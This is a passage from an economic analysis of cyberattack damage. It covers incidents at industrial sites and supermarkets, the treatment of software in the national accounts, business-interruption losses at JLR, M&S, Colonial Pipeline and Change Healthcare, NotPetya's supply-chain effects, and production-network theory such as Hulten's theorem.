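At two sites the attackers also disabled protection relays, which disconnect equipment before an electrical fault can ruin it. This could have been a step towards destroying something larger, but no such damage followed. CERT Polska calculates that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a smaller heat and power plant, also in December 2025. The attack shut down a steam turbine, but the operators restored it after a short outage and customers kept their heating.

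In another stoppage, suspected Iranian hackers took a small British power plant offline for four days in July 2026, with no noticeable effect on the national supply, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026).

Physical damage from cyberattacks has mostly been local. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a Danish village where someone cut the water pressure to zero, leaving 450 homes without water. The next day the pressure surged and burst underground pipes. The control system's password was 1234. At a meat plant near Los Angeles, hackers turned off the refrigeration, which spoiled more than 2,000 pounds of meat, and an ammonia leak forced workers to evacuate.

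In October 2026, attackers raised the temperature settings of refrigeration units in French supermarkets that ran software from the Danish company Danfoss. Some units reportedly reached 50°C, and a few caught fire. *The Cost of Losing Your Cool* (Warring, Kraatz-Dunkel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected stores at about 350, but the French government counted 700, according to the Associated Press (*Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says*, 2026).

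The attack destroyed mostly food. One store manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day but threw out €3,000 of products (Parker, Che and Meddings, *French Supermarket Hack Exposes Cyber Vulnerabilities in Retail*, 2026). If all 700 stores lost that much, the total would be €2.1 million, which is consistent with the "millions of euros" reported in *French Supermarkets' Cyber Insurance Unlikely to Cover Food Losses, Insurers Say* (Claims Journal, 2026). Supermarkets in several European countries reported a second suspected wave on 2 November (Claims Journal, *Supermarkets Across Europe Report New Suspected Freezer Hack*, 2026).

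AI matters more for the steps of an attack that used to take expertise, such as working out which setting on an unfamiliar controller would cause harm, than for guessing 1234 or trying a default password, which attackers can do without it. If AI can supply that expertise, attacks that need the kind of knowledge behind Stuxnet may become more common, though there is no sign of this in the cases so far.

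### Software and data in the national accounts

Software that a firm buys or writes for its own long-term use counts as capital. American statistics classify it as an intellectual property product, along with research and development and artistic originals such as films. In 2024 this category made up 15.1% of private business capital (which excludes housing) but 41.5% of its depreciation, according to Poleg's *Old/New*. A dollar of it therefore loses value about four times as fast as a dollar of buildings and equipment.

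The category was worth $5.42 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), which implies about $36 trillion for all private business capital. Software's own share must be well below 15%, and it is possible to estimate it from spending. The bureau's *Private fixed investment* (2026) series shows businesses investing in software at a rate of $710 billion a year in late 2024, and 10% more a year later. If software loses 40% of its value each year, an assumption, and investment grows by 10%, the stock settles at about

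investment ÷ (depreciation rate + growth rate) = $710 billion ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) ≈ $1.4 trillion

That is about 4% of private business capital. Most of it is hard to destroy because other copies exist. The software that firms write for themselves is the part most likely to exist in only a few places. Firms invested $97 billion in it in 2024, roughly a seventh of the total, according to the bureau's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025).

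The American capital stock figures leave out data, as Poleg notes. If an attacker erased a hospital's patient records and every backup, the measured capital stock would not change. The international accounting standard adopted in 2025 counts data as an asset, but countries will take years to apply it.

### Software retired early

Warring and colleagues report that many of the French refrigeration units were past the end of their supported life and no longer received security updates. The units still cooled food well, but they had become obsolete, losing value without any physical damage. Owners of such machines may have to retire them early because nobody will make them secure.

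Suppose a shop buys a €10,000 refrigeration controller and expects to use it for ten years. If a flaw that nobody will patch forces the shop to replace it after six, the shop loses four years of use, worth about €4,000 if the value falls evenly. Disconnecting the controller from the internet might cost almost nothing, but the shop would lose remote monitoring. Many owners will disconnect their devices rather than replace them, so a count of unsafe devices overstates the capital lost.

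Retiring software early could still cost more than all the physical destruction, because it affects every owner of a product, including those who are never attacked. If AI uncovered flaws in old programs so quickly that software lost 50% of its value each year instead of 40%, American businesses would lose another $140 billion of capital a year, a little under 0.5% of GDP. Faster capital loss would also tend to lower output in the long run. No one has measured such a speed-up, and AI also makes it cheaper to rewrite old programs, so the net effect could be much smaller or even favourable.

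### Could a cyberattack match the destruction of a war?

The Natanz enrichment site has suffered both a cyberattack and bombing, which allows a rough comparison. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges over several months. Israeli strikes destroyed about 14,000 underground and a large enrichment hall above ground, according to Israel National News' *Natanz enrichment site targeted in strikes*. The underground centrifuges failed because the strikes disrupted their power supply. An attacker who cut the power through a computer network might in principle do similar damage to the centrifuges, but would also have to disable the backup supply, and could not demolish the hall.

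For a whole economy, the gap is probably much wider. Suppose a war destroys 10% of American business capital, or $3.6 trillion. If an attacker permanently erased every copy of every program in the country, which is practically impossible, the loss would be about $1.4 trillion by the estimate above. To match the war, the attacker would also have to destroy $2.2 trillion of structures and equipment. Malware can damage some of these, for example by starting a fire in a freezer, but no computer can harm most of them, such as bridges.

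Power stations are among the more exposed assets. Destroying 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, somewhat less than a tenth of the American total, would mean wrecking 200 generators of 500 megawatts each. Even if those power stations became worthless, the loss would be $100 billion at about $1 million per megawatt, which is less than 0.3% of business capital.

The lost electricity would matter far more than the lost machines. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and buyers commonly wait two years or more for one. CNN reported that some experts feared after the Aurora test that coordinated attacks could cause damage that would take months to fix. A hundred large transformers might be worth only around $1 billion, but if attackers destroyed that many, utilities would quickly run out of spares and factories could not replace all the lost transformers at once.

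An attacker would find it hard to damage machines at many large plants. Plants differ, so a method that works at one may fail at the next. Many also have mechanical safety devices that no one can switch off over a network. After the first few failures, operators elsewhere could disconnect their controls and run equipment by hand. AI could reduce the work of studying each plant, but it would not remove the mechanical safety devices.

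Cheap, identical equipment connected directly to the internet is easier to damage in large numbers, as the French attack showed, because the same instructions work on every unit. But owners can usually replace it much faster than a transformer.

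## Interrupted production at a single company

Most companies that suffer a serious cyber incident keep their buildings and machines but lose working time, because staff cannot take orders, run the production line or send invoices until the computers work again. Insurers call the resulting loss business interruption. For a single company, the lost output comes to

loss = value added per day × days stopped × share of output affected × (1 − recapture)

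Recapture is the fraction of the lost output that the company makes up later or that competitors produce instead.

Suppose a furniture factory with value added of £100,000 a day loses its computers for ten days. Its staff can still make 40% of the usual output from paper orders, so it loses 60%. Afterwards they make up half of the shortfall by working weekends. The loss is £100,000 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = £300,000. If the factory normally sells £300,000 of furniture a day, multiplying daily sales by ten days would give £3 million, ten times the actual loss.

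### What sets each term

How long production stops depends mostly on how fast technicians can restore the systems. They have to find out how the intruder got in, close that route, rebuild the affected machines from clean copies and reconnect them in the right order. Managers often keep healthy machines switched off until they know which ones are clean. Output returns gradually, so a company that reopens after three weeks may lose the equivalent of five weeks of output.

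The share of output affected depends on how much staff can do without computers. Saudi Aramco's oil production ran on isolated networks, so it continued after the 2012 cyberattack while office workers used typewriters. A small firm with a few dozen orders a day can manage on paper. A modern car plant cannot, because successive vehicles on the line need different parts from hundreds of suppliers.

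A company's ability to recapture lost production depends first on its spare capacity. A factory that normally uses 80% of its capacity can raise output by a quarter, so it needs four weeks at full speed to make up one lost week. A factory that already runs day and night has no spare capacity to do this. A company with stocks of finished goods can keep supplying customers during the stoppage, but it still needs spare capacity to refill the warehouse afterwards. Some output, such as a night in a hotel room, can't be sold later at all.

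The recapture rate also depends on whose loss one measures. When a customer buys from a rival, the victim loses the sale, but the country loses no output if the rival produces at home and has spare capacity. If the rival produces abroad, the country loses output but the world does not.

### Jaguar Land Rover

At the end of August 2025, hackers broke into Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Motors. JLR responded by shutting down its own systems, which severely disrupted production and sales, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to a loose hacking collective called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. There is no public evidence that AI played a part, but an AI-driven attack that idled the same factories for as long would cost as much.

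Production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped on 1 September for roughly five weeks, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Some of the first systems to return handled supplier payments and spare parts rather than car production. On 25 September, JLR said it had increased its capacity to process invoices and was clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers. Its spare parts distribution centre was also returning to full operation, so that dealers could service customers' cars. The plants restarted in stages from early October, and production was back to normal by mid-November.

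The backlog mattered because a bankrupt supplier cannot resume deliveries. JLR's supply chain, the largest in the British car industry, employs around 120,000 people, according to The Independent. At the end of September the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. Its export credit agency, UK Export Finance, would cover most of the loan if JLR failed to repay it, according to the security publication teiss. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing unless JLR defaults, so the £1.5 billion is not part of the cost of the attack.

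JLR also began paying some suppliers early. It normally pays 60 days after receiving an invoice, but under the new scheme it paid most of the price shortly after placing an order, up to 120 days sooner than usual.

### The £1.9 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit. According to Wells (2025), the CMC estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers, dealers and local businesses. The CMC ranked the attack in category 3 on its five-point scale for cyber incidents.

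The CMC worked from public financial accounts, sales volumes and supplier data, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). It did not have JLR's internal figures. *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), in NFDA's newsletter for car dealers, reports that the CMC estimated the stoppage cut JLR's production by about 5,000 vehicles a week and cost the company about £108 million a week. The £108 million consists of lost profit and the fixed costs JLR had to keep paying.

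The CMC also counted suppliers' and dealers' losses and the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding computer systems, but not any ransom. JLR itself bore more than half of the total.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast production recovered, which nobody knew when the CMC published it in October. Computer Weekly reports that the analysts modelled the recovery on how car production restarted after the first Covid lockdown. According to BusinessCloud, they assumed that JLR would be back to normal in early January 2026. The plants were back to normal about seven weeks sooner, so the true cost may be nearer the bottom of the range.

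### Sales, profit and output

Early reports of JLR's losses differed by a factor of 15, mostly because they measured different things. Autocar Professional's *Jaguar Land Rover Faces Mounting Costs from Global Cyber Attack, BBC Reports* quotes Charles Tennant, a former chief engineer at Land Rover, as telling the BBC that JLR normally had sales of about £75 million a day and was losing about £5 million a day in profit. Retail Systems cites analysts who put the losses at around £50 million a week.

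| Measure | Per week | Over five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sales | £525 million | £2,625 million |
| Missed profit and fixed costs (CMC) | £108 million | £540 million |
| Losses according to analysts | £50 million | £250 million |
| Missed profit alone | £35 million | £175 million |

Sales greatly overstate the output JLR lost. Most of the price of a car covers steel, electronics, seats and other inputs that JLR buys, and JLR did not use these up while production was stopped. Suppliers lost output too, but that loss belongs in their own value added, so counting it in JLR's sales as well would count it twice. Tennant's sales figure also covers JLR's worldwide business, including cars built outside Britain.

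Profit alone understates the loss, because JLR kept paying thousands of people who could not build cars, and the work they would have done is part of the lost output. Value added consists mainly of wages, profit and wear on equipment, so the CMC's £108 million is the closest of the four figures to the value added required in the formula. It is probably a little too high, because it includes fixed costs, some of which are for bought services such as insurance.

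JLR's revenue also fell by more than its value added. Revenue for the quarter that ended in September was £4.9 billion, down 24% from a year earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery. That is a fall of about £1.5 billion, and American tariffs caused some of it. At £108 million a week, the four weeks of stoppage in that quarter cost about £430 million of value added.

### Working the formula

A figure of £108 million a week is £21.6 million per working day. JLR's British car production stopped entirely for 25 working days. If output then rose evenly from nothing to normal over another five weeks, JLR lost an average of half its normal output over those 25 working days.

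| Assumption | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five-week stoppage only | £21.6m × 25 × 1 | £540 million |
| Stoppage and five-week restart | £540m + £21.6m × 25 × 0.5 | £810 million |
| The same, with 35% recapture | £810m × (1 − 0.35) | about £530 million |
| Stoppage and restart lasting until early January | £540m + £21.6m × 65 × 0.5 | about £1,240 million |

The 35% comes from a possibility reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’*. People in the industry thought JLR could add shifts and run at 120% of its previous output for three months. Thirteen weeks at 20% extra would produce 2.6 weeks' worth of cars, about 35% of the 7.5 weeks lost. But extra shifts cost more per car, and they make sense only if enough buyers have waited. When a customer gave up on a Range Rover and bought a BMW built in Germany, Britain lost the output from that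 sale.

The CMC estimated that more than half of the £1.9 billion loss fell on JLR, which implies a cost to the company of at least £950 million. The formula gives £810 million without recapture. Adding the £196 million of exceptional costs that JLR reported from the attack, according to ComplexDiscovery, brings the total to about £1 billion. The two methods agree fairly well, but this is a weak test because both start from the same £108 million a week. The remaining £900 million or so of the CMC's estimate fell on other businesses, which a formula for one company leaves out.

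### What the attack did to UK GDP

National statistics provide a more independent check. The Office for National Statistics found that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth. GDP fell by 0.1%, so it would have risen slightly if vehicle output had held steady. Over the third quarter, the fall in vehicle output took 0.06 points off growth, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, and GDP grew by 0.1%.

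British GDP is about £250 billion a month, so 0.17% of it is roughly £425 million. The formula gives a similar amount for September, £475 million (22 working days at £21.6 million each). But the official figure covers the entire vehicle industry, including parts makers. The ONS also quotes the industry's trade body, which blamed part of the fall on restructuring at a commercial vehicle plant. JLR's own lost output that month was therefore probably below £425 million, and the formula's result looks somewhat too high.

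Even if October had been as bad as September, the vehicle industry would have lost about £850 million of output in the two months, less than half of the CMC's £1.9 billion total. Some of the difference is money spent on recovery, and some is output lost by dealers, hauliers and other firms outside the vehicle industry. The CMC also expected losses to continue into the new year. Its figure is better understood as an estimate of what the attack cost British businesses than of how much GDP the country lost.

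The Bank of England's November 2025 *Monetary Policy Report* named the attack as one reason for weak growth. The official third-quarter growth figure, published a week later, was even lower than the Bank had expected, according to BLM Forum (2025).

The effect on growth soon reversed. Vehicle output jumped by about a quarter in November as JLR's plants returned to normal, which raised GDP growth that month. The attack's full cost of £1.9 billion is about 0.06% of a year's GDP. Although it was the costliest cyberattack in the country's history, it slightly reduced growth for one quarter, with no sign so far of a lasting fall in output.

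### Marks and Spencer

After a ransomware attack in April 2025, the retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) took down its online shop for about six weeks but kept its stores open. While the online shop was down, customers' average daily spending at M&S fell by 22%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. At the Co-op, a grocery chain attacked around the same time, spending fell by 11% in the first 30 days.

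M&S forecast that the attack would reduce its operating profit by about £300 million, according to TechRadar's *M&S and Co-op hacks publicly defined as a single attack*. AlgeriaTech later put M&S's lost sales at £324 million and its one-off recovery costs at £101.6 million, and reported that insurers paid the company £100 million. Online clothing sales fell 42.9%, while store sales fell only 3.4%.

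British output fell by much less than M&S's sales, because someone who could not order a shirt from M&S could easily buy one from another British shop. Next, a rival clothing chain, attributed part of its strong sales that summer to disruption at a major competitor. Suppose a third of the £324 million was value added and British rivals took three quarters of the lost business. The national loss of output would then be

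£324 million × 1/3 × (1 − 0.75) = £27 million

Both fractions are assumptions, but with similar fractions, the recovery work still cost the country more than the missed sales did. The insurance payment only moved part of the cost from M&S to its insurers.

The CMC estimated that the M&S and Co-op attacks together cost £270 million to £440 million. According to ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare*, the total includes lost sales at the two retailers, losses at their partners and suppliers, and legal and recovery costs. If the CMC did not subtract the extra business other shops gained, the national loss was probably far smaller.

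### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, criminals used ransomware to lock office computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose network carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline because it could not be sure how far the intruders had got, although the ransomware did not reach the equipment that runs the pumps. It restarted the pipeline after about five days. The company paid the ransom quickly, but the criminals' unlocking tool was so slow that technicians kept restoring systems from backups.

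Colonial's own lost output was small. The pipeline carries about 2.5 million barrels a day, but Colonial mostly earns a fee for moving fuel that belongs to others. Assuming an average fee of $1.50 a barrel, the company lost less than $4 million a day, or about $19 million in total. The fuel was worth around $200 million a day, but its owners could still use or sell it later.

Most of the harm fell on people who needed the fuel. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, some of them sooner because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. If a plumber could not reach a customer, that lost output does not appear in Colonial's value added. When others cannot work without a company's product, the formula leaves out their losses.

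The shutdown may still have been sensible. If Colonial's managers thought there was a 5% chance that the intruders would cause a $1 billion spill, closing the pipeline avoided an expected loss of $50 million, more than the company gave up in fees. But the company did not bear the losses that fuel shortages caused others, so closing could be better for Colonial even if it was worse for the country. Better monitoring would have helped in either case, because a company that can quickly confirm its control systems are not compromised has less reason to shut down.

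### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between insurers and hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. It handles about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024 it disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack, and some services stayed down for weeks.

Most doctors kept treating patients but could not get paid. In the formula's terms, the attack stopped much of Change Healthcare's output but a far smaller share of American healthcare. Recapture was also high, because medical offices could submit most of the delayed claims later or through another intermediary. Some patients, however, could not fill a prescription or had to wait for an insurer to approve their treatment.

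The delayed payments were much larger than the output lost. A medical practice that borrows $200,000 for two months at 9% a year pays $3,000 in interest, and it eventually receives the $200,000 it was owed. If no bank will lend to it, it may have to lay off staff or close, which would reduce output. UnitedHealth lent healthcare providers about $9 billion without interest to prevent this.

UnitedHealth put its own cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, including recovery work and lost business. Legal costs may continue for years because several government bodies have sued Change Healthcare for failing to protect people's data, as Surnow notes.

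### The French supermarkets

In *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, Martin (2026) reports that the October 2026 attack on refrigeration units hit chains including Intermarché, Netto and Coopérative U.

No official body has published a measured total. Early estimates were several million euros, but Intermarché's chief executive spoke of "tens of millions of euros nationwide in a single day" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping*).

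If the total was €20 million, the 700 affected stores lost about €29,000 each on average, roughly ten times what the store manager in Normandy threw out. But *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d'Intermarché* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports losses of several tens of thousands of euros at one store in Haguenau and more than €200,000 at another. The higher total is therefore plausible, though the stores that make the news tend to be the worst hit.

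Lost sales probably added little to the cost. Suppose a store has value added of €10,000 a day, earns 40% of it from chilled and frozen food, and needs two days to repair its refrigerators. If shoppers buy half of the missing food later or at another shop, the formula gives a loss of €10,000 × 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = €4,000, far less than the €29,000 of spoiled stock. Intermarché said its insurance does not cover this kind of incident, according to Blick's *Une cyberattaque vise des systèmes frigorifiques en France* (2026), so the retailers may have to bear most of the cost themselves.

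Nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. Landymore thinks they probably did because AI is now so common among programmers, but that reasoning would apply to almost any recent attack.

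## How a shutdown spreads through supply chains

A company's shutdown can cost its customers and suppliers more than it costs the company, as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown probably did. Gofman (2020), an economist at the University of Rochester, describes three ways the harm can spread. First, the company delivers less to customers and orders less from suppliers. Second, it gives customers less time to pay and asks suppliers for more time to pay them. Third, malware can spread between the companies if their computers are linked.

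A country's total loss from a shutdown depends mostly on how well other businesses manage without the missing product. A simple rule gives a good estimate of the loss if they manage easily, but the estimate can be too low by a factor of 20 or more if they cannot.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved the rule in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, use it as their starting point. For a small change in one industry,

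% change in GDP = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in the industry's productivity

American electricity producers have sales equal to about 4% of GDP. If their productivity falls by 1%, so that the same workers, fuel and machines generate 1% less power, GDP falls by about 0.04%.

The rule uses sales because a factory that becomes less productive wastes some of the steel and electronics it buys, so the value of those inputs is part of the loss. Sales greatly overstated the output that Jaguar Land Rover lost because its factories had stopped and were not wasting inputs in this way.

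The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which the price of a product equals the value of the last unit to its buyers. When the supply of electricity falls slightly, buyers give up their least valuable uses, which were worth roughly what they paid. Rearranging their production gains them almost nothing at first, because they had already chosen the best arrangement they could find. An industry's sales are therefore enough to estimate the loss from a small disruption, without knowing who supplies whom.

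Baqaee and Farhi point out that this rule cannot be right for a large fall in productivity. Walmart's sales, like those of electricity, are about 4% of American GDP, so the rule implies that a given fall in productivity would be equally harmful in either. But shoppers can go to another supermarket, while a factory without power has to stop. The rule applies only to the first small loss, and each further unit lost may be worth more than the one before.

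### When buyers cannot replace an input

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers can replace one input with another. If an input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the others, an elasticity of 0.2 means that buyers use 0.2% less of it relative to the others. With an elasticity of 1, buyers always spend the same share of their money on the input, and Hulten's rule holds even for large losses. With an elasticity of zero, production requires inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half of one input halves the output.

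Baqaee and Farhi give a formula for a simple economy in which nobody can move workers or machines between industries. If *s* is the input's normal share of sales, *q* is the fraction of it that remains and *e* is the elasticity, then output as a fraction of its normal level is

output = (*s* × *q*^*r* + 1 − *s*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*e*

For an input with a 1% share and an elasticity of 0.2, *r* equals −4. If half of the input disappears, 0.5^−4 is 16, and the bracketed term equals 0.01 × 16 + 0.99 = 1.15. Raising 1.15 to the power −0.25 gives 0.966, so output falls by 3.4%. If 80% of the input disappears, the bracketed term equals 7.24 and output falls by 39%.

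| Share of the input lost | Hulten's rule (elasticity 1) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.2 | Fixed recipe (elasticity 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 39% | 80% |

The column for Hulten's rule uses logarithms, the usual method for large changes. Multiplying the 1% share by the percentage lost would instead give 0.5% and 0.8% for the two larger losses.

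Except for the fixed recipe, the columns agree when the loss is small. They diverge for larger losses because the input gets more expensive as it becomes scarce. With an elasticity of 0.2, buyers spend 1% of their money on the input in normal times, 14% when half of it is gone, and 86% when 80% is gone. Hulten's rule would still be correct for the next small loss if it were applied with the new share, but someone who looks up the share before the incident will find only 1%.

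Gains do not make up for such losses, because doubling the same input would raise output by only 0.2%, while halving it lowers output by 3.4%. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) explains that ups and downs in different industries cancel out on average under Hulten's rule, but not when the elasticity differs from 1. In Baqaee and Farhi's simulations of the American economy, this effect lowers average output by between 0.2% and 1.3%. Frequent incidents could therefore keep output below its potential even if good years were as common as bad ones, though this would reduce the level of output rather than slow its growth.

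Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend during the oil shocks of the 1970s. Oil sales were 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.23% of world GDP. By 1979 the share had risen to 7.6%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, raises the loss to 0.61%. Oil is a useful comparison for digital services because nearly every industry needs it, but a 13% shortage is mild compared with a complete outage.

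### Why the short run is the hard case

The 39% figure applies if workers and machines stay where they are. If companies could freely move them into producing the damaged input, Baqaee and Farhi's formula for that case gives a loss of only 3.2%, with the same elasticity and 80% fall in productivity. But moving them takes months or years, and after a cyberattack it may not help at all, because extra workers cannot decrypt a server.

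Prices also need time to adjust. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, argue that most economic models miss the first phase of a disruption because they assume that scarce goods already go to whoever values them most. But contracts fix prices and quantities for a while, so a toy maker may receive its usual chips while a car plant that needs the same chips sits idle.

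Elliott and Jackson consider a 5% shortage in the computer chip market, which is worth about $500 billion a year. In the long run, chips cost about 5% more to produce, and the loss is $25 billion. In the short run, every manufacturer that needs chips makes 5% less. Products that contain chips are worth about $5 trillion a year, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much. The short-run figure is an upper limit, because some manufacturers can buy from unaffected plants or use a different design.

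The larger figure also assumes that the shortage lasts all year. A two-week shortage would cost about $10 billion. Most cyber incidents are short, which limits their damage. If an input like the one in the table fell by 80% for two weeks, output would fall by 39% during that time. That loss would equal 1.5% of a year's output, and companies would make up part of it later.

Elliott and Jackson quote Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who mocked economists for applying the simple rule to a power failure. Economists would reason that electricity is 4% of the economy, so losing 80% of it could shrink the economy by no more than about 3%. Summers thought everyone else would see that "when there wasn't any electricity, there wasn't really going to be much economy".

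Debt can also make the rule fail. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves that this happens when firms pay extra to borrow because lenders cannot foresee the shock. The effect can then be larger or smaller than the rule predicts, depending on how much each industry has borrowed.

### Which digital services are hard to replace

Some digital services, like electricity, cost little compared with the work that stops without them. A retailer might spend a thousandth of its revenue on the service that checks its employees' passwords, but if that service fails, nobody can open the ordering system. Work also stops when a company loses the cloud hosting for its main programs, or when warehouse workers or port crane operators lose the software they use to locate goods and containers.

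Other services are easier to do without. Staff can phone each other when video calls fail, and a company can usually send its invoices a week late. Change Healthcare's customers could partly do without its services, since most doctors kept treating patients. A customer's bill for a service is therefore a poor guide to the damage from losing it, and a better guide is how much work the staff could still do on the first morning without it.

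Companies cannot stockpile digital services. A car plant with a week's supply of brake discs can keep running for a week without its supplier, while a company that loses its cloud hosting stops at once. A rival cloud company can add capacity much faster than a rival factory can, but that helps only customers who already keep a recent copy of their data and programs elsewhere.

AI models may become harder to replace over time. At first, a company that uses one to answer its customers can go back to human staff if the model goes down. After a few years, it may have dismissed the people who knew how to do the work, and a day-long outage would then stop that work for the whole day.

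### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russia's military intelligence agency released the NotPetya malware to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the malware spread much further and calls the attack the most damaging cyberattack in history.

The hackers began with M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to file their taxes. They planted a backdoor in the program and through it infected most companies operating in Ukraine, including the local branches of multinationals. The malware then spread through each company's network without human help. It broke into other computers with EternalBlue, a tool that the American National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked that April, and it used Mimikatz to read administrators' passwords from a computer's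 memory.

Microsoft had already published a patch against EternalBlue, but companies had to install it on every computer. NotPetya could enter through one unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to log in to patched ones. Many companies reportedly delayed updates because they feared disrupting their other software.

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes. Victims could not recover their data by paying, so they had to rebuild their systems.

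The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Meanwhile, its staff worked by hand, and they used paper documents at its terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey. Its shipping volume fell by only 20%, so most of a shipping line's work was evidently possible without its usual computers, at least for ten days and at great effort. The shutdown cost Maersk about $300 million in lost revenue, repairs and other expenses.

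The attack cost the drug maker Merck about $670 million in 2017. It interrupted Merck's manufacturing, research and sales, and the company could not fill some orders, including vaccines for the CDC, the American public health agency. FedEx lost $400 million, mostly at its European delivery business, TNT Express, where staff were still doing some tasks by hand six weeks later. The food company Mondelez lost $180 million. Including four smaller cases, Crosignani and colleagues count $1.8 billion of reported costs at eight listed companies.

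These costs overstate the victims' lost output, partly because some sales were only delayed. The skincare company Beiersdorf, for example, made €35 million of sales one quarter late.

The best-known figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg for a 2018 Wired article. The assessment's breakdown is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the figure includes lost sales, repairs, or losses to victims' customers. The figure is best read as an informed guess.

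The $1.8 billion is certainly too low as a worldwide total. Crosignani and colleagues left out all Ukrainian and Russian companies, unlisted firms, government agencies and hospitals. They also excluded some large victims, such as the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain, because they lacked data on those companies' trading partners.

### What happened to the victims' customers

NotPetya is useful to economists because a company's exposure depended largely on whether it had an office in Ukraine. Crosignani and colleagues illustrate this with two similar American makers of medical equipment. One ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, a shipping line that NotPetya did not hit. Neither could have foreseen that its choice of shipping line would matter, so a later difference in their profits is probably due to the attack.

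The study uses data from 2014 to 2018 to compare 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight victims with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country, before and after the attack. The customers and the companies they were compared with had followed similar trends before the attack, which makes the comparison more credible.

Annual operating profit at the affected customers fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison group. A typical company in the sample earns about 5% of its assets a year, so they lost around a quarter of a normal year's profit. The loss fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost profit equal to 2.9% of their assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss.

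Crosignani and colleagues estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the victims' own. But the 1.3% estimate behind that total has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the data are compatible with a total anywhere from about $1 billion to $14 billion. The method may overstate the national loss. If an unaffected rival took business from an affected customer, the comparison counts the rival's gain as part of the customer's loss.

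Adding $7.3 billion to $1.8 billion gives about $9 billion, close to the White House figure. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the two totals cover different victims and the White House made its assessment before the study existed.

The study found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on the victims' suppliers. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers, however, clearly did suffer in 2025. Many of them probably made parts that fit no other company's cars, whereas a firm that sold cardboard to Mondelez could look for another buyer.

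Affected customers covered the shortfall by using up cash and borrowing. Their long-term debt rose by about 1% of assets, and American customers drew an extra 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points of their existing bank credit lines. They did not significantly reduce employment or investment. This matters for growth because a company that keeps investing can return to its old path. But the attack came during an economic expansion, when credit was easy, and customers might have cut back in a recession.

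Within six months, affected customers had also formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with suppliers in the victim's industry than comparable companies had. In 2018 they became more likely to drop the supplier that had failed them. Customers with few suppliers made most of these changes. A victim can therefore lose customers for years because of a few weeks of downtime, although the country loses little if the new supplier is as good as the old one.

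### Storms and an earthquake

Studies of natural disasters find the same mechanism with much more data. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) examines major American disasters over more than 30 years. American listed companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, which let the researchers match suppliers in a disaster area with customers elsewhere.

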